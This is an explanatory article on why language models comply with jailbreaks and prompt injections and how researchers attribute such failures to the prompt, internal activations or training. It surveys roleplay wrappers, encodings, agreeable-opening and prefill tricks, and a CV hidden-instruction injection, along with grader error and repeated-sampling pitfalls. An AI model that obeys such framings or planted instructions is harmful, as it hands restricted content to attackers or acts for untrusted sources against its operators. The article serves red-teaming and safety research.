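# Why language models fail under adversarial prompts, and how to attribute a failure to its cause

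## What an adversarial prompt does, and three places to look for a cause

An adversarial prompt is an input written to make a language model do something that its training or instructions rule out. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime or with spreading misinformation. But a model that refuses a request in one wording may answer the same request in another. Whoever tests or builds the model then has to explain why, and they use the explanation to choose whether to try another prompt, another measurement or another way of training.

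Suppose someone asks a model for instructions that would help cause harm, and the model refuses. The person then puts the same request inside a fictional assignment that casts the model as a professional who needs the information and must deliver a report in a set format. The model writes the report, instructions included, even though the prompt still states the request openly in ordinary English. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) tests four such assignments on four fairly small models whose parameters anyone can download. Depending on the model and the set of requests, the models refused 41.0–99.4% of the plain requests but only 0–10.4% of those placed inside an assignment.

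### How a model comes to refuse

A language model predicts which token, a word or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text, and it writes by adding one token at a time. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of text. The model learns facts, styles and genres in the process, as well as some dangerous knowledge. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of instructions and good responses, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it with more questions. Safety training teaches it to refuse some requests. People or other AI systems judge candidate answers, and the training makes the preferred ones more likely.

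A model can still have the knowledge behind an answer it refuses to give. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) points out that a jailbreak draws out an ability the system already has, whereas much of the earlier work on attacking AI systems aimed to make them err.

A conversation reaches the model as one long text, in which labels mark the source, or role, of each piece. In the format that OpenAI documents for its gpt-oss models, markers open and close the user's turn, and another marker opens the assistant's turn, where the model continues the text. The format has five roles, which the documentation ranks in this order for when instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. (The application builder's standing instructions, which most people call the system prompt, go in the developer message.) Such a ranking is an instruction hierarchy, the rule that instructions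 from a more trusted role prevail over conflicting ones from a less trusted role. The labels are tokens like the rest of the text, and no separate mechanism inside the model enforces the rule, so the model has to learn in training how much weight to give them.

Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, in which they work towards an answer before giving it. The gpt-oss models put this trace in a separate channel of the assistant's turn, and OpenAI warns developers not to show it to users because OpenAI did not train it to meet the same safety standard as the final answer. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) treats reasoning as a separate role. This is more useful for diagnosis than treating it as part of the assistant's turn, because a model is supposed to act on its own reasoning but be warier of a user's message, and it can fail by confusing the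 two.

A language model processes the incoming text through a stack of layers to compute the next token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42; both are models in the roleplay case. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called its activations. Attention updates them with information from other tokens, and a component called the multilayer perceptron transforms each token's activations separately. A token's activations can therefore reflect much of the text before it. This matters most for the last few tokens before the answer, which form the label that opens the assistant's turn (four tokens in Llama's format, three in Gemma's). The label is the same whatever the user has asked, but the model computes the first token of its answer from the activations at the end of that label.

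Researchers often read activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to pick out one property. They collect activations from texts that have the property and texts that lack it, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fit a weighted sum of the activation values that separates the two groups. If the same sum also separates texts that weren't used in the fitting, the activations carry information about the property in a readable form. But the model may not use that information, and the probe may have found a different property from the intended one. Ye and colleagues give the example of a probe trained on ordinary chats to detect the user's role. Text with the user label also tends to look like questions, so the probe would learn the style along with the label.

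### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt from the user that obtains an answer the model would otherwise refuse. Wei and colleagues describe it with two prompts, P and P′. P asks for something developers trained the model to avoid, and P′ is a modified prompt the attacker submits to get an on-topic answer to P. Here, the plain request is P and the fictional assignment is P′. A diagnosis needs both because it has to explain the difference between them.

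A prompt injection is an adversarial prompt that a model obeys even though its source has no authority to instruct the model. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that instructs a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV that orders the model to approve it. The model obeys that line, although it should treat the CV only as material to assess. According to the post, this happens because a model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data and only predicts the next token, so developers may never be able to rule out such attacks completely.

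People often confuse "jailbreak" and "prompt injection", so Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, published a post to separate them. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, explains why the classes overlap without either containing the other. "Jailbreak" refers to an attack's goal and target, which is content that the model's safety training holds back, while "prompt injection" refers to an attack's method. A prompt that gets a company's support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, because safety training doesn't forbid that recommendation.

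Papers disagree on exactly what counts as prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis require the attack to override an instruction from an application or a user, so someone writing to a model with no system prompt cannot inject anything. Ye and colleagues count text that impersonates a more trusted role, including a user's message written to look like the model's own reasoning. This wider definition is more useful for diagnosis because an experiment can test whether the model treats text as coming from a source it did not come from.

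The two kinds of failure also differ in what needs explaining. In the roleplay case, the model complies with a request it would normally refuse, so it makes sense to ask about harm recognition, the model's internal registering of a request as harmful (as distinct from refusing it). In the CV case, approving a candidate is harmless in itself, and the model would not normally refuse to do it. Obeying the hidden line is wrong only because of where the instruction came from, so a test for harm recognition would probably find nothing useful.

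### Three answers to one question

Suppose a car leaves the road on a bend. This bend was icy and the previous one was not, the wheels had locked, and the manufacturer had not fitted anti-lock brakes. It would be odd to ask which of these was the real cause, because the first concerns the road, the second what happened in the car, and the third how the car was built.

Someone who asks "Why did the model answer?" may likewise want to know which part of the prompt made the difference, which internal state changed so that the model answered instead of refusing, or what in the model's training caused that change to have this effect.

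All three call for the same kind of evidence, which is an intervention. Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of causal studies of jailbreaks, write the average effect of a factor x on an outcome y as

E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)]

where "do" means that the experimenter sets x and does not merely observe it. Let y be 1 when the model answers a harmful request harmfully and 0 when it does not. Each of the two terms is then a compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully (papers often call it the attack success rate), and the effect is the difference between two such rates. The factor x can be a phrase in the prompt, an activation or, given the money to train a model twice, a body of training data. The survey sorts its studies along similar lines. It separates replacing tokens in the input from changing neurons, layers or representations inside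 the model, and it lists analyses of the training process apart from analyses of the model's components.

In the roleplay case, looking for the cause in the prompt gives a fairly specific answer. Chowdhury and colleagues divided the assignment into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions about task and format, and found that the effect of each part depended on which others were present. For example, the scenario and the instructions had a larger effect together than either had alone. This kind of answer depends on how closely the compared prompts match. For three of the four models, the plain request came with a one-line system message that the wrapped request lacked, so the large fall in refusal reflects both the added roleplay and the missing system message. The experiment on the separate parts kept the system message fixed.

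To look for the cause in the model's computation, Chowdhury and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and measured how far apart their activations were. When the fictional assignment surrounded the request, the difference stayed strong over the request's own tokens but shrank by the label that opens the assistant's turn. When the researchers edited the activations at that label to undo the change, without altering the prompt, refusals came back. At selected settings the model refused every request in the group, but the researchers had built the edit from the same requests they tested it on, and they call the test exploratory. Comparing prompts could not have led to this answer, because a model that doesn't represent the harm may write the same report as one that represents it but doesn't refuse.

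Why a weaker signal at a few tokens leads to compliance is a question about training, and the evidence on it is thinner. Wei and colleagues proposed that safety training either conflicts with the other aims of training or fails to reach inputs that pretraining covers. They tested the idea by writing prompts that it predicted would succeed, on commercial models they could not retrain, so their evidence about training is indirect. More direct evidence requires training a model differently and comparing the results. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with roleplay in *Beware of Your Po!*. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to play 95 characters, with a separate model for each, and average refusal of plain harmful requests fell from 98.46% to 74.78%. They also tried five known jailbreak methods on models trained for a subset of ten characters. Roleplay training lowered average refusal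 of these jailbreaks from 78.80% to 46.10% in Llama but raised it slightly in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Training on roleplay can therefore weaken refusal, but its effect on jailbreaks seems to vary with the model. These results don't show that such training explains the fictional assignment, because no one has varied the training in that case.

One could explain the failure in the opening case in three ways: the scenario and the instructions together caused it, a harm-related signal weakened just before the answer began, and safety training had not tied refusal firmly enough to the content of a request. The third explanation is still a hypothesis. All three can be true at once, and evidence for one is not evidence against the others.

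Explanations compete directly only when they are at the same level. If one researcher says the model registered the harm and another says it did not, they cannot both be right about the same failure. But evidence at one level can weaken an explanation at another. For example, if the model still represents harmful and harmless requests differently when they are framed as fiction, it is harder to argue that safety training failed because the model cannot tell them apart inside a story.

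### Who needs which answer

Red-teamers attack a system to find its failures before other people do. Of the three places to look for a cause, the prompt is usually the one they can use, because many of them work through a chat window and have no access to activations. They also can't try every prompt. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 possible 50-token inputs. A red-teamer who knows which part of a successful prompt caused the failure can keep that part and vary the rest, and may find that a hundred successful prompts all exploit the same failure.

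An interpretability researcher, who studies what goes on inside models, wants to know which computation caused the failure and needs the model's parameters to find out. The explanation has practical use if it supports a monitor that reads activations while the model runs, or a safeguard that keeps the harm-related signal strong until the response begins. It may apply to only one model, because Chowdhury and colleagues traced the effect to particular components only in Llama-3.1-8B and caution that other models may not share them.

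A training team can partly work out what to change in the next round of training without looking inside the model. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a training set of 830 to 1,330 cases, depending on the model, in which the model refuses a plain request but answers the jailbroken version. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) calls jailbreaking "a failure of invariance", because changing the surface of the prompt changes the output even though the intent stays the same. Its method trains the model to refuse the jailbroken request as it refuses the plain one. Pairs of prompts are enough for this kind of training, but it can succeed without acting on the cause of the failure. If the repair then fails on a new kind of framing, the team will want to know whether the model failed to detect the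 harm or detected it and answered anyway, since the two would probably call for different training data.

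## Confirming that there is a failure to explain

Before anyone can explain why a model gave a harmful answer, they have to check that the answer was harmful and that the model would have refused the plain request. Either check is easy to get wrong, even with a lot of data.

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models whose parameters anyone can download, three small (up to 31 billion parameters) and five large. MLCommons is a consortium of companies and universities that runs AI benchmarks. The researchers sent each model 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, such as violent crime and violations of privacy. They sent each request first in plain form, then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The results cover eleven techniques, which the researchers describe only by category so that developers can't train models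 against them.

Grading software judged 11.08% of the replies to plain requests unsafe, compared with 18.65% of the replies to jailbreaks. The researchers call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three small models, but it was negative for three of the five large models (Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6), meaning that jailbreaks produced a smaller share of unsafe replies than plain requests did.

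It would be odd if attacking a model made it safer. Whether that happened here depends on what the grader counted as unsafe, how often its labels were wrong, and whether the models understood the rewritten requests.

### What counts as a harmful answer

The simplest automatic grader searches a reply for phrases like "I cannot help with that" and counts the jailbreak as a success if it finds none. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) had people rate 1,361 replies from 0 to 1 and found that keyword matching scored the same replies 0.484 higher on average. They also tried to reproduce a published result in which translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4 in 43% of cases, but the full replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

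Their own grader is a language model that notes whether a reply refuses and rates how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An empty reply therefore scores zero, just as a refusal does. On average this grader's scores were only 0.012 above the human ones.

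The choice of grader still matters. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three fairly small models. One method translated each request into four languages that are rare in training data. Its success rate was 96.0% according to keyword matching but 2.7% according to a language model that followed Souly and colleagues' scoring instructions. No one has checked this second grader against human labels, so 2.7% may be wrong too. But when the researchers read 50 of one model's replies, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The model had apparently treated the request as a translation task. Safety training did not fail in those 31 cases, so there is no such failure to explain.

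Some studies judge replies by standards other than usefulness. Maple and colleagues give each reply two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and another for whether it gives information that would materially help someone carry it out. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either score makes the reply unsafe, so a reply that scores 2 for endorsing violence is unsafe even if it contains no instructions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compares automatic graders with human labels, uses a standard based on compliance, so malicious code can count as harmful even if it would not run.

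The best standard depends on the question. Someone who wants to know why refusal failed should probably count a sincere but incompetent attempt to comply, because the model did stop refusing, but that attempt should get less weight if the question is how dangerous the model is. Either way, the same standard has to apply to the plain request and the adversarial prompt.

The request itself also has to be harmful, because a model that answers a permitted question hasn't failed, even if the prompt around it is strange. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, looked through 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier jailbreak study and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Among the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not,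 and the other seven were borderline.

### When the grader is wrong

A grader can make two kinds of error: it can flag a safe reply as harmful, or miss a harmful one. Let r be the true compliance rate, f the share of safe replies that the grader wrongly flags, and m the share of harmful replies that it misses. In this notation, the formula that Chouldechova and colleagues give for the rate one should expect to observe is

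observed rate = (1 − m) × r + f × (1 − r)

and solving it for the true rate gives

r = (observed rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

Suppose a grader wrongly flags 5% of safe replies and misses 10% of harmful ones. It measures a compliance rate of 6% for plain requests and 31% for adversarial prompts. The corrected rates are (0.06 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about 1.2%, and (0.31 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about 30.6%.

The correction barely changes the failure rate on adversarial prompts, but it removes most of the apparent failures on plain requests. The grader flags 60 of 1,000 replies to plain requests, but only about 11 of those are harmful, and the other 49 are grading errors. A researcher who tries to explain one of these flagged replies will therefore be studying a grading error about four times out of five. For the adversarial prompts, only about 35 of 310 flagged replies are errors.

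This calculation assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on both sets of replies. The observed gap is then the true gap multiplied by 1 − m − f, which is 0.85 here. Such errors shrink a gap, but they can't make a positive gap negative unless the grader does worse than chance. Grading errors alone could explain the negative gaps in the MLCommons results only if the grader erred at different rates on replies to plain requests and to jailbreaks.

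That could easily happen, because jailbreaks often produce strangely formatted replies. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a hypothetical grader that is 80% accurate on each of two systems, both of which comply half the time. It reports compliance rates of 60% for the first and 46% for the second, because it wrongly flags more of the first system's safe replies and misses more of the second's harmful ones. Overall accuracy is therefore not enough, and someone has to label a sample of replies to each kind of prompt by hand and calculate f and m separately for each.

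Compared with human labels, the MLCommons benchmark's grader missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Maple and colleagues had tuned it to miss as few unsafe replies as possible, which tends to produce more false flags. A grader with these error rates should flag at least 37.9% of replies from any model, even one that never gives an unsafe reply, but the benchmark's two overall rates are far below that. Putting them into the formula gives impossible negative compliance rates. The error rates from the labelled replies therefore can't hold across the whole benchmark, perhaps because the labelled set, which the researchers built from 15 requests and ten jailbreaks, was harder to grade. They also caution against reading the absolute rates as precise.

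Low rates are especially sensitive to grading errors. The rate for violent crime rose from 1.56% for plain requests to 16.67% under attack, the largest gap of any kind of harm. But 1.56% is only three of the 192 replies that eight models gave to 24 requests, so misgrading one of those three would change the rate by a third.

Other graders have similar trouble. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled 6,642 replies that a version of Souly and colleagues' grader had flagged as harmful. They judged only 1,437 of them, or 22%, to be harmful (the paper prints its two percentages the wrong way round). Four other automatic graders were, on average, only slightly better than chance at telling which of these replies were harmful. These were hard cases, since the first grader had flagged every one, and the other graders would presumably do better on a typical mixture that includes plain refusals.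 The study also can't show how many harmful replies the first grader missed. But people who search for jailbreaks collect this kind of flagged reply, and they should read a few before trying to explain them.

### One attempt or many

Models usually choose each token with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. The same model can refuse a request once and answer the identical request the next time. If it complies with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in K attempts is

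1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of failing on each attempt. The chance of at least one failure in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If one researcher tries a plain request once and another tries an adversarial prompt ten times, they could report failure rates of 5% and 40% even though the adversarial framing made no difference.

The formula applies to one request with a fixed p, and it can mislead when p is an average over many requests. Suppose a model answers one in twenty requests on every attempt and never answers the others. Its average rate is also 5%, but after ten attempts at each request it has still answered only 5% of them. The number of attempts can therefore matter a lot or not at all, depending on how the failures are spread across requests, and finding out requires recording the result of every attempt.

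Published comparisons do confuse the chance of success in one attempt with the chance of success over many. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a 2023 study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study counted its own method as successful if the best-scoring of 392 replies passed, but the rival got only one reply per request. Over 392 independent attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt gives about a 98% chance of at least one success.

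Repeating a plain request can achieve much of what a jailbreak does, at least on older models. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests mentioned above to Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, the grader counted at least one reply as a success. The study that introduced the requests had reported 31% for a single attempt on this model, and 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreak methods. These figures are only roughly comparable because the graders differed and some of the requests weren't harmful. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to a Llama 2 model 100 times each. In their single-attempt test, neither keyword matching nor a stricter grader had counted any successes on the plain requests. After 100 attempts, keyword matching counted a success for every request, and the stricter grader counted one for half of them. One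 of the researchers read the replies informally and put the figure at about 42%.

Grading errors accumulate in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe replies as harmful, and its errors are independent, it will count about 39.5% of requests as successful attacks after 50 attempts each, even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

Before looking for a cause, one should send the plain request and the adversarial prompt the same number of times, with the same system message and temperature, and compare the share of replies that are harmful. If the model gives a harmful reply to the plain request in 5 of 100 attempts and to the adversarial version in 6, there's no reason to think the framing had an effect. A difference between 0 and 60 would clearly need explaining.

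### When a safe reply means the model could not answer

Maple and colleagues consider three explanations for the negative and near-zero gaps. The model may have failed to decode or follow the rewritten request. The grader may have failed to understand a reply in an unusual format. Or the model may have detected the jailbreak technique and refused because of it. Their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

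There is some indirect evidence on whether models replied safely because they couldn't decode the request. Jailbreaks that hid the request in an encoding or in unusual characters were among the least successful, with unsafe rates of 12.0–14.9%, while role-play and template jailbreaks reached 35.7%. Maple and colleagues suggest that the low rates for encodings may partly reflect models that couldn't read the request. However, small models should struggle most with decoding, and they had the largest gaps. Failure to decode may explain some safe replies, but it doesn't explain why three large models did better under attack.

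Jailbreaks can make models less capable. Souly and colleagues tested this in 2024 by applying 37 jailbreak methods to requests for Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. Since Dolphin would answer anyway, any change in the quality of its answers had to come from a change in ability. The methods that were best at getting other models to answer tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. The researchers found a similar pattern when they applied the same methods to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o.

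Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more directly. Even experts may find it hard to say whether a dangerous set of instructions would work, but anyone can check the answer to a maths problem. So they made models refuse maths, either with a system prompt or by further training, and then used jailbreaks to get the answers back. They define the jailbreak tax as

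(original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

where the second figure counts only the problems that the model attempted. If a model originally solved 90% of the problems and the jailbroken model solves 45% of those it attempts, the tax is 50%. Methods that rewrote the prompt heavily cost as much as 92% of accuracy, while filling the prompt with example dialogues cost very little. Getting past a refusal and getting a competent answer are therefore separate achievements.

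A framing, such as an encoding, can reduce a model's ability so much that it can't give a harmful answer, even if nothing in its training would stop it. Its reply then looks safe. But the next version may read the same encoding better and answer the request in full, without any change in its safety training.

A tester can check why a model gave a safe reply by putting a matched harmless request in the same framing. Suppose a model replies safely to an encoded dangerous request. The tester then encodes a question about cleaning a bicycle chain in the same way. If the model explains how to clean the chain, it can read the encoding, so its safe reply to the dangerous request was more likely a refusal based on content. If it produces nonsense, it probably can't read the encoding, and the safe reply is not evidence of safety. If it refuses, it is probably reacting to the encoding itself.

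The harmless request has to be about as hard as the harmful one, or success on it proves little. Nikolić and colleagues reworded maths problems to be about things like bombs, so that a model's ordinary safety training would make it refuse. To control for difficulty, they also reworded the problems to be about unicorns and other harmless oddities, and kept only those the model could solve in that form. If the model then failed on the dangerous-sounding version, the odd wording was unlikely to be the reason.

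This control doesn't show whether the grader can read the replies. To check that, someone has to decode a sample by hand or give the grader known harmful replies in the same format. The MLCommons benchmark had no harmless control, though Maple and colleagues say they may later test refusals triggered by the jailbreak technique separately from refusals triggered by the harmful request. They also recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores, since a system that never does anything useful would get a perfect safety score.

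The harmless control is also useful when a jailbreak succeeds. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request stated plainly, answers it inside a story, and answers a harmless request equally well inside the same story. The model can clearly work within the story, and it distinguishes the two requests outside it. We then need to explain why that distinction no longer leads to a refusal inside the story.

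## Choosing a list of candidate causes

Anyone who explains a jailbreak picks from a list of possible explanations, even if they never write it down. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request stated plainly but answer it when it is part of a story. One researcher may attribute the failure to role-play, another to a conflict between helpfulness and safety, and a third to a safeguard that relied on the request's stated purpose. All three could be describing the same event, so more evidence won't settle who is right until we know which of these explanations compete.

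Researchers have published many lists of candidate causes, usually called taxonomies. They differ mainly in whether they sort prompts, weaknesses left by training, or stages at which a safeguard can fail. For diagnosis, the categories in a list should not overlap, so that two people would assign the same failure to the same category. They should also cover the failures that occur. Finally, each category should lead to a prediction that the others don't, because otherwise no experiment could distinguish them.

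Several jailbreak taxonomies are of little use for diagnosing a failure because they list features of the prompt alongside causes of the failure. A list of diagnoses that read "fever, cough, influenza" would have the same problem. A patient with influenza may have all three, so finding a fever would not count against influenza.

### Lists of techniques

The most familiar taxonomies sort prompts by technique. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) bases one on earlier classifications and a challenge in which 48 master's students attacked Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model. Their nine tasks ranged from obtaining harmful information to making the model reveal a hidden word. The students produced 1,364 dialogues, mostly in Italian, of which 185 succeeded.

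The researchers labelled the dialogues by hand, using seven families of technique: impersonation and fiction, claims of special privileges, persuasion, overloading the model, encoding, conflicting goals, and planting misleading material in the conversation. (They call the last family data poisoning, although it leaves the training data alone.)

A dialogue can belong to more than one of these families, so their counts add up to 2,296, far more than the number of dialogues. Their successes add up to 311, although only 185 dialogues succeeded. Impersonation and fiction appeared in 696 dialogues, of which 15.1% succeeded, compared with 6.4% of the 110 dialogues that used no technique. But many of those 696 also used another technique, which may explain the higher success rate. The tasks also varied in difficulty, so a technique could look effective because students used it on an easy task.

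The families don't cover everything either. The 51 dialogues that relied on strings found by automatic search had the highest success rate, 23.5%, and the researchers put them in a separate category. The labels are also hard to recover from the text. When Giarrusso and colleagues gave 91 of the successful dialogues to GPT-5, it found on average 22% of the human family labels, and 26% when it also had the taxonomy. These low rates may reflect GPT-5's limits as much as the categories', but a diagnosis that depends on such labels needs some evidence that different people would assign the same ones.

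The designers of a taxonomy can require that its categories not overlap. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) set six requirements for the taxonomy behind the MLCommons benchmark, including that each prompt belongs to exactly one category. They argue that overlapping categories weaken agreement between annotators and make results from different organisations hard to compare. This requirement is sensible for a benchmark, which needs a balanced sample of attacks and stable totals.

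The taxonomy also requires annotators to classify each prompt from its text alone, without looking at any model's reply, which makes it less useful for diagnosis. Suppose two models answer the same encoded request, one because it didn't detect the harm and the other because it detected the harm but didn't refuse. Both failures get the same label because the prompt is the same. We can predict from a category such as "encoding" that encoded requests will sometimes work, but not what will happen inside the model when they do.

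Zhou, Sun and Meng, in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, similarly complain that existing surveys describe how people carry out attacks but explain little about why the attacks succeed. They instead sort 43 published methods by four weaknesses. Two come from training: unfamiliar kinds of input and learned patterns of human behaviour. The other two arise while the model runs: attention spread too thinly over the prompt, and a tendency to continue whatever answer has begun. Their table assigns more than one weakness to 31 of the 43 methods.

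That overlap may be accurate, since a prompt can exploit two weaknesses at once. The larger problem is that the three researchers assigned the labels by applying definitions to published methods. For example, they attributed one method's success to thinly spread attention because the method builds up a long conversation. That cause is plausible, but testing it would require measuring or changing the model's attention.

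### Weaknesses left by training

Wei and colleagues proposed two causes in training, the first of which they called competing objectives. Models are trained to refuse harmful requests, but also to follow instructions and continue text plausibly, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, an attacker may ask the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it. A refusal rarely follows such an opening in ordinary text, so the model goes on to answer the request.

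To test this, the researchers changed the part of each prompt that should matter if they were right. GPT-4 answered 7 of 32 harmful requests when instructed to begin with an agreeable opening, but only 2 when instructed to begin with a bare greeting. With a second prompt, which instructed it to avoid the usual wording of refusals, GPT-4 answered 8 of the 32. It answered none when the researchers reversed those rules to encourage apologies. The first difference is small enough to be chance, but the second is harder to attribute to chance. Claude v1.3 refused all 32 requests with the agreeable opening, so a conflict that makes one model fail may not have the same effect on another.

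The second proposed cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse requests in that form. The main example used a common text encoding. GPT-4 answered 11 of the 32 requests when both the request and the answer were encoded, compared with 1 when the requests were in plain text.

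But it answered only 3 when just the request was encoded and 2 when just the answer was, so an unfamiliar input can't be the whole explanation. Wei and colleagues infer from the effect of encoded answers that the beginning of an answer influences whether the model refuses. The agreeable opening, their first example of competing objectives, exploits the same property, so the two causes overlap even in the examples chosen to illustrate them.

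They also argued that scale, meaning larger models and more data, would cure neither problem. For competing objectives, they pointed to what training maximises. In the method behind InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, this is roughly

reward for preferred answers − β × (distance from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text)

where β and γ set how much the last two terms count. Refusing harmful requests can only help through the first term. Training therefore has to trade it off against the other two, however large the model is.

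For mismatched generalization, the argument is that a larger model understands more kinds of input, and safety training may have missed some of the new ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a harmful answer to only one of the 32 encoded requests, but 29 of its replies were unclear, apparently because it couldn't read the encoding. GPT-4 could read it, which gave it a weakness that the less capable model lacked.

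Those results date from 2023, and newer models handle some disguises well. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with two simple ways of disguising the letters or words of a request. Both disguises drew out slightly less harmful information than the plain requests did, and some replies pointed out the disguise before refusing. Developers can evidently fix a particular weakness. This doesn't refute the argument about scale, because developers have presumably changed their safety training since 2023 as well as enlarging their models.

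Stronger evidence would come from changing the training and measuring the effect. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to refuse three kinds of unfinished harmful prompt. Most of the kinds left out of this training became more likely to produce harmful text. Mismatched generalization would explain why the training didn't help with those kinds, but not why it made them worse. The training also helped more with complete prompts than with the unfinished ones it had used. The paper suggests that an abrupt refusal conflicts with the model's tendency to continue an unfinished text coherently, which is a case of competing objectives.

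Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, offer further support for mismatched generalization. They found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b resisted known techniques much better when they were used alone than when they were combined, and concluded that safety training had covered the techniques separately but not together. They also suggest a different cause, that combinations overload the model's reasoning, and their experiment can't separate the two. The experiment was also small, with one model and 70 prompts in seven categories of harm.

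Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, tried to define the two causes more exactly. Let T be all the text in pretraining, and let H and D be the answers that the safety data mark as helpful and as harmful. In this notation, their account is

competing objectives: H ∩ D (answers that are both helpful and harmful)

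mismatched generalization: T \ (H ∪ D) (text that the safety data do not cover)

They add a third weakness, lack of robustness. In parts of D with too few examples, a small change to a prompt can undo a refusal. The fourth category, mixed attacks, covers attacks that exploit more than one weakness.

These definitions clarify the causes but are hard to apply. The difference between no examples and too few is a matter of degree, and people outside the company usually can't see the safety data. Any case where causes overlap can go in the mixed category, but that doesn't show which weakness mattered. Researchers also disagree about how to classify cases. When an attacker can write the first words of the model's answer, Peláez-González and colleagues classify the attack as mismatched generalization. Wei and colleagues used competing objectives for a similar attack, in which the prompt asks the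 model to write those words itself. The attacker has more control in the first case, but in both the model continues an answer that has begun by agreeing.

Either cause could explain the failure on the fictional assignment described earlier. The instructions about task and format may have competed with the training to refuse, or the safety training may have included too few assignments of that kind. A developer could test which explanation is right by adding such assignments to the safety training. This should fix a gap in coverage, but if the objectives compete, it would only shift the balance between them, and a more insistent prompt might shift it back. Someone with only the finished model can't run this test. Neither explanation establishes whether the model recognised the harm.

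### Stages at which a safeguard fails

A stage model divides refusal into steps, so that one can ask which step failed. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju describe four checkpoints. A safeguard can examine either the request or the answer, and in each it can look for forbidden wording or for harmful intent. They wrote 13 ways of changing a prompt, each aimed at one checkpoint, and applied them to 81 harmful requests. A language model then graded each reply from 0 for a complete refusal to 3 for full compliance. Their main measure is

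weighted rate = average grade / 3

which they express as a percentage.

For GPT-5, the weighted rate was 7% for plain requests and 10% for prompts that disguised the wording. It rose to 62% for prompts that gave the request a legitimate purpose, such as research, and to over 80% for prompts aimed at either checkpoint on the answer. Most of the 62% came from partial answers, since GPT-5 complied fully in only 7% of those cases. Someone who counts only full compliance would therefore see few failures at that checkpoint.

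The prompts aimed at the answer also gave the request a legitimate purpose, as Dhahbi and Thimmaraju point out. The results for those prompts therefore combine two effects, and don't by themselves show that models check their answers less well than they check requests. The categories are exclusive only as a record of what the researchers were aiming at, because a single prompt can have effects that belong to more than one category.

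The checkpoints also may not exist. The researchers call their pipeline "a useful abstraction rather than a claim about internal architecture", because safety training affects the whole model. A separate filter that reads finished answers is a real stage, and an engineer can test it alone. But inside the model, a successful prompt aimed at the fourth checkpoint would look the same whether that checkpoint had failed or never existed.

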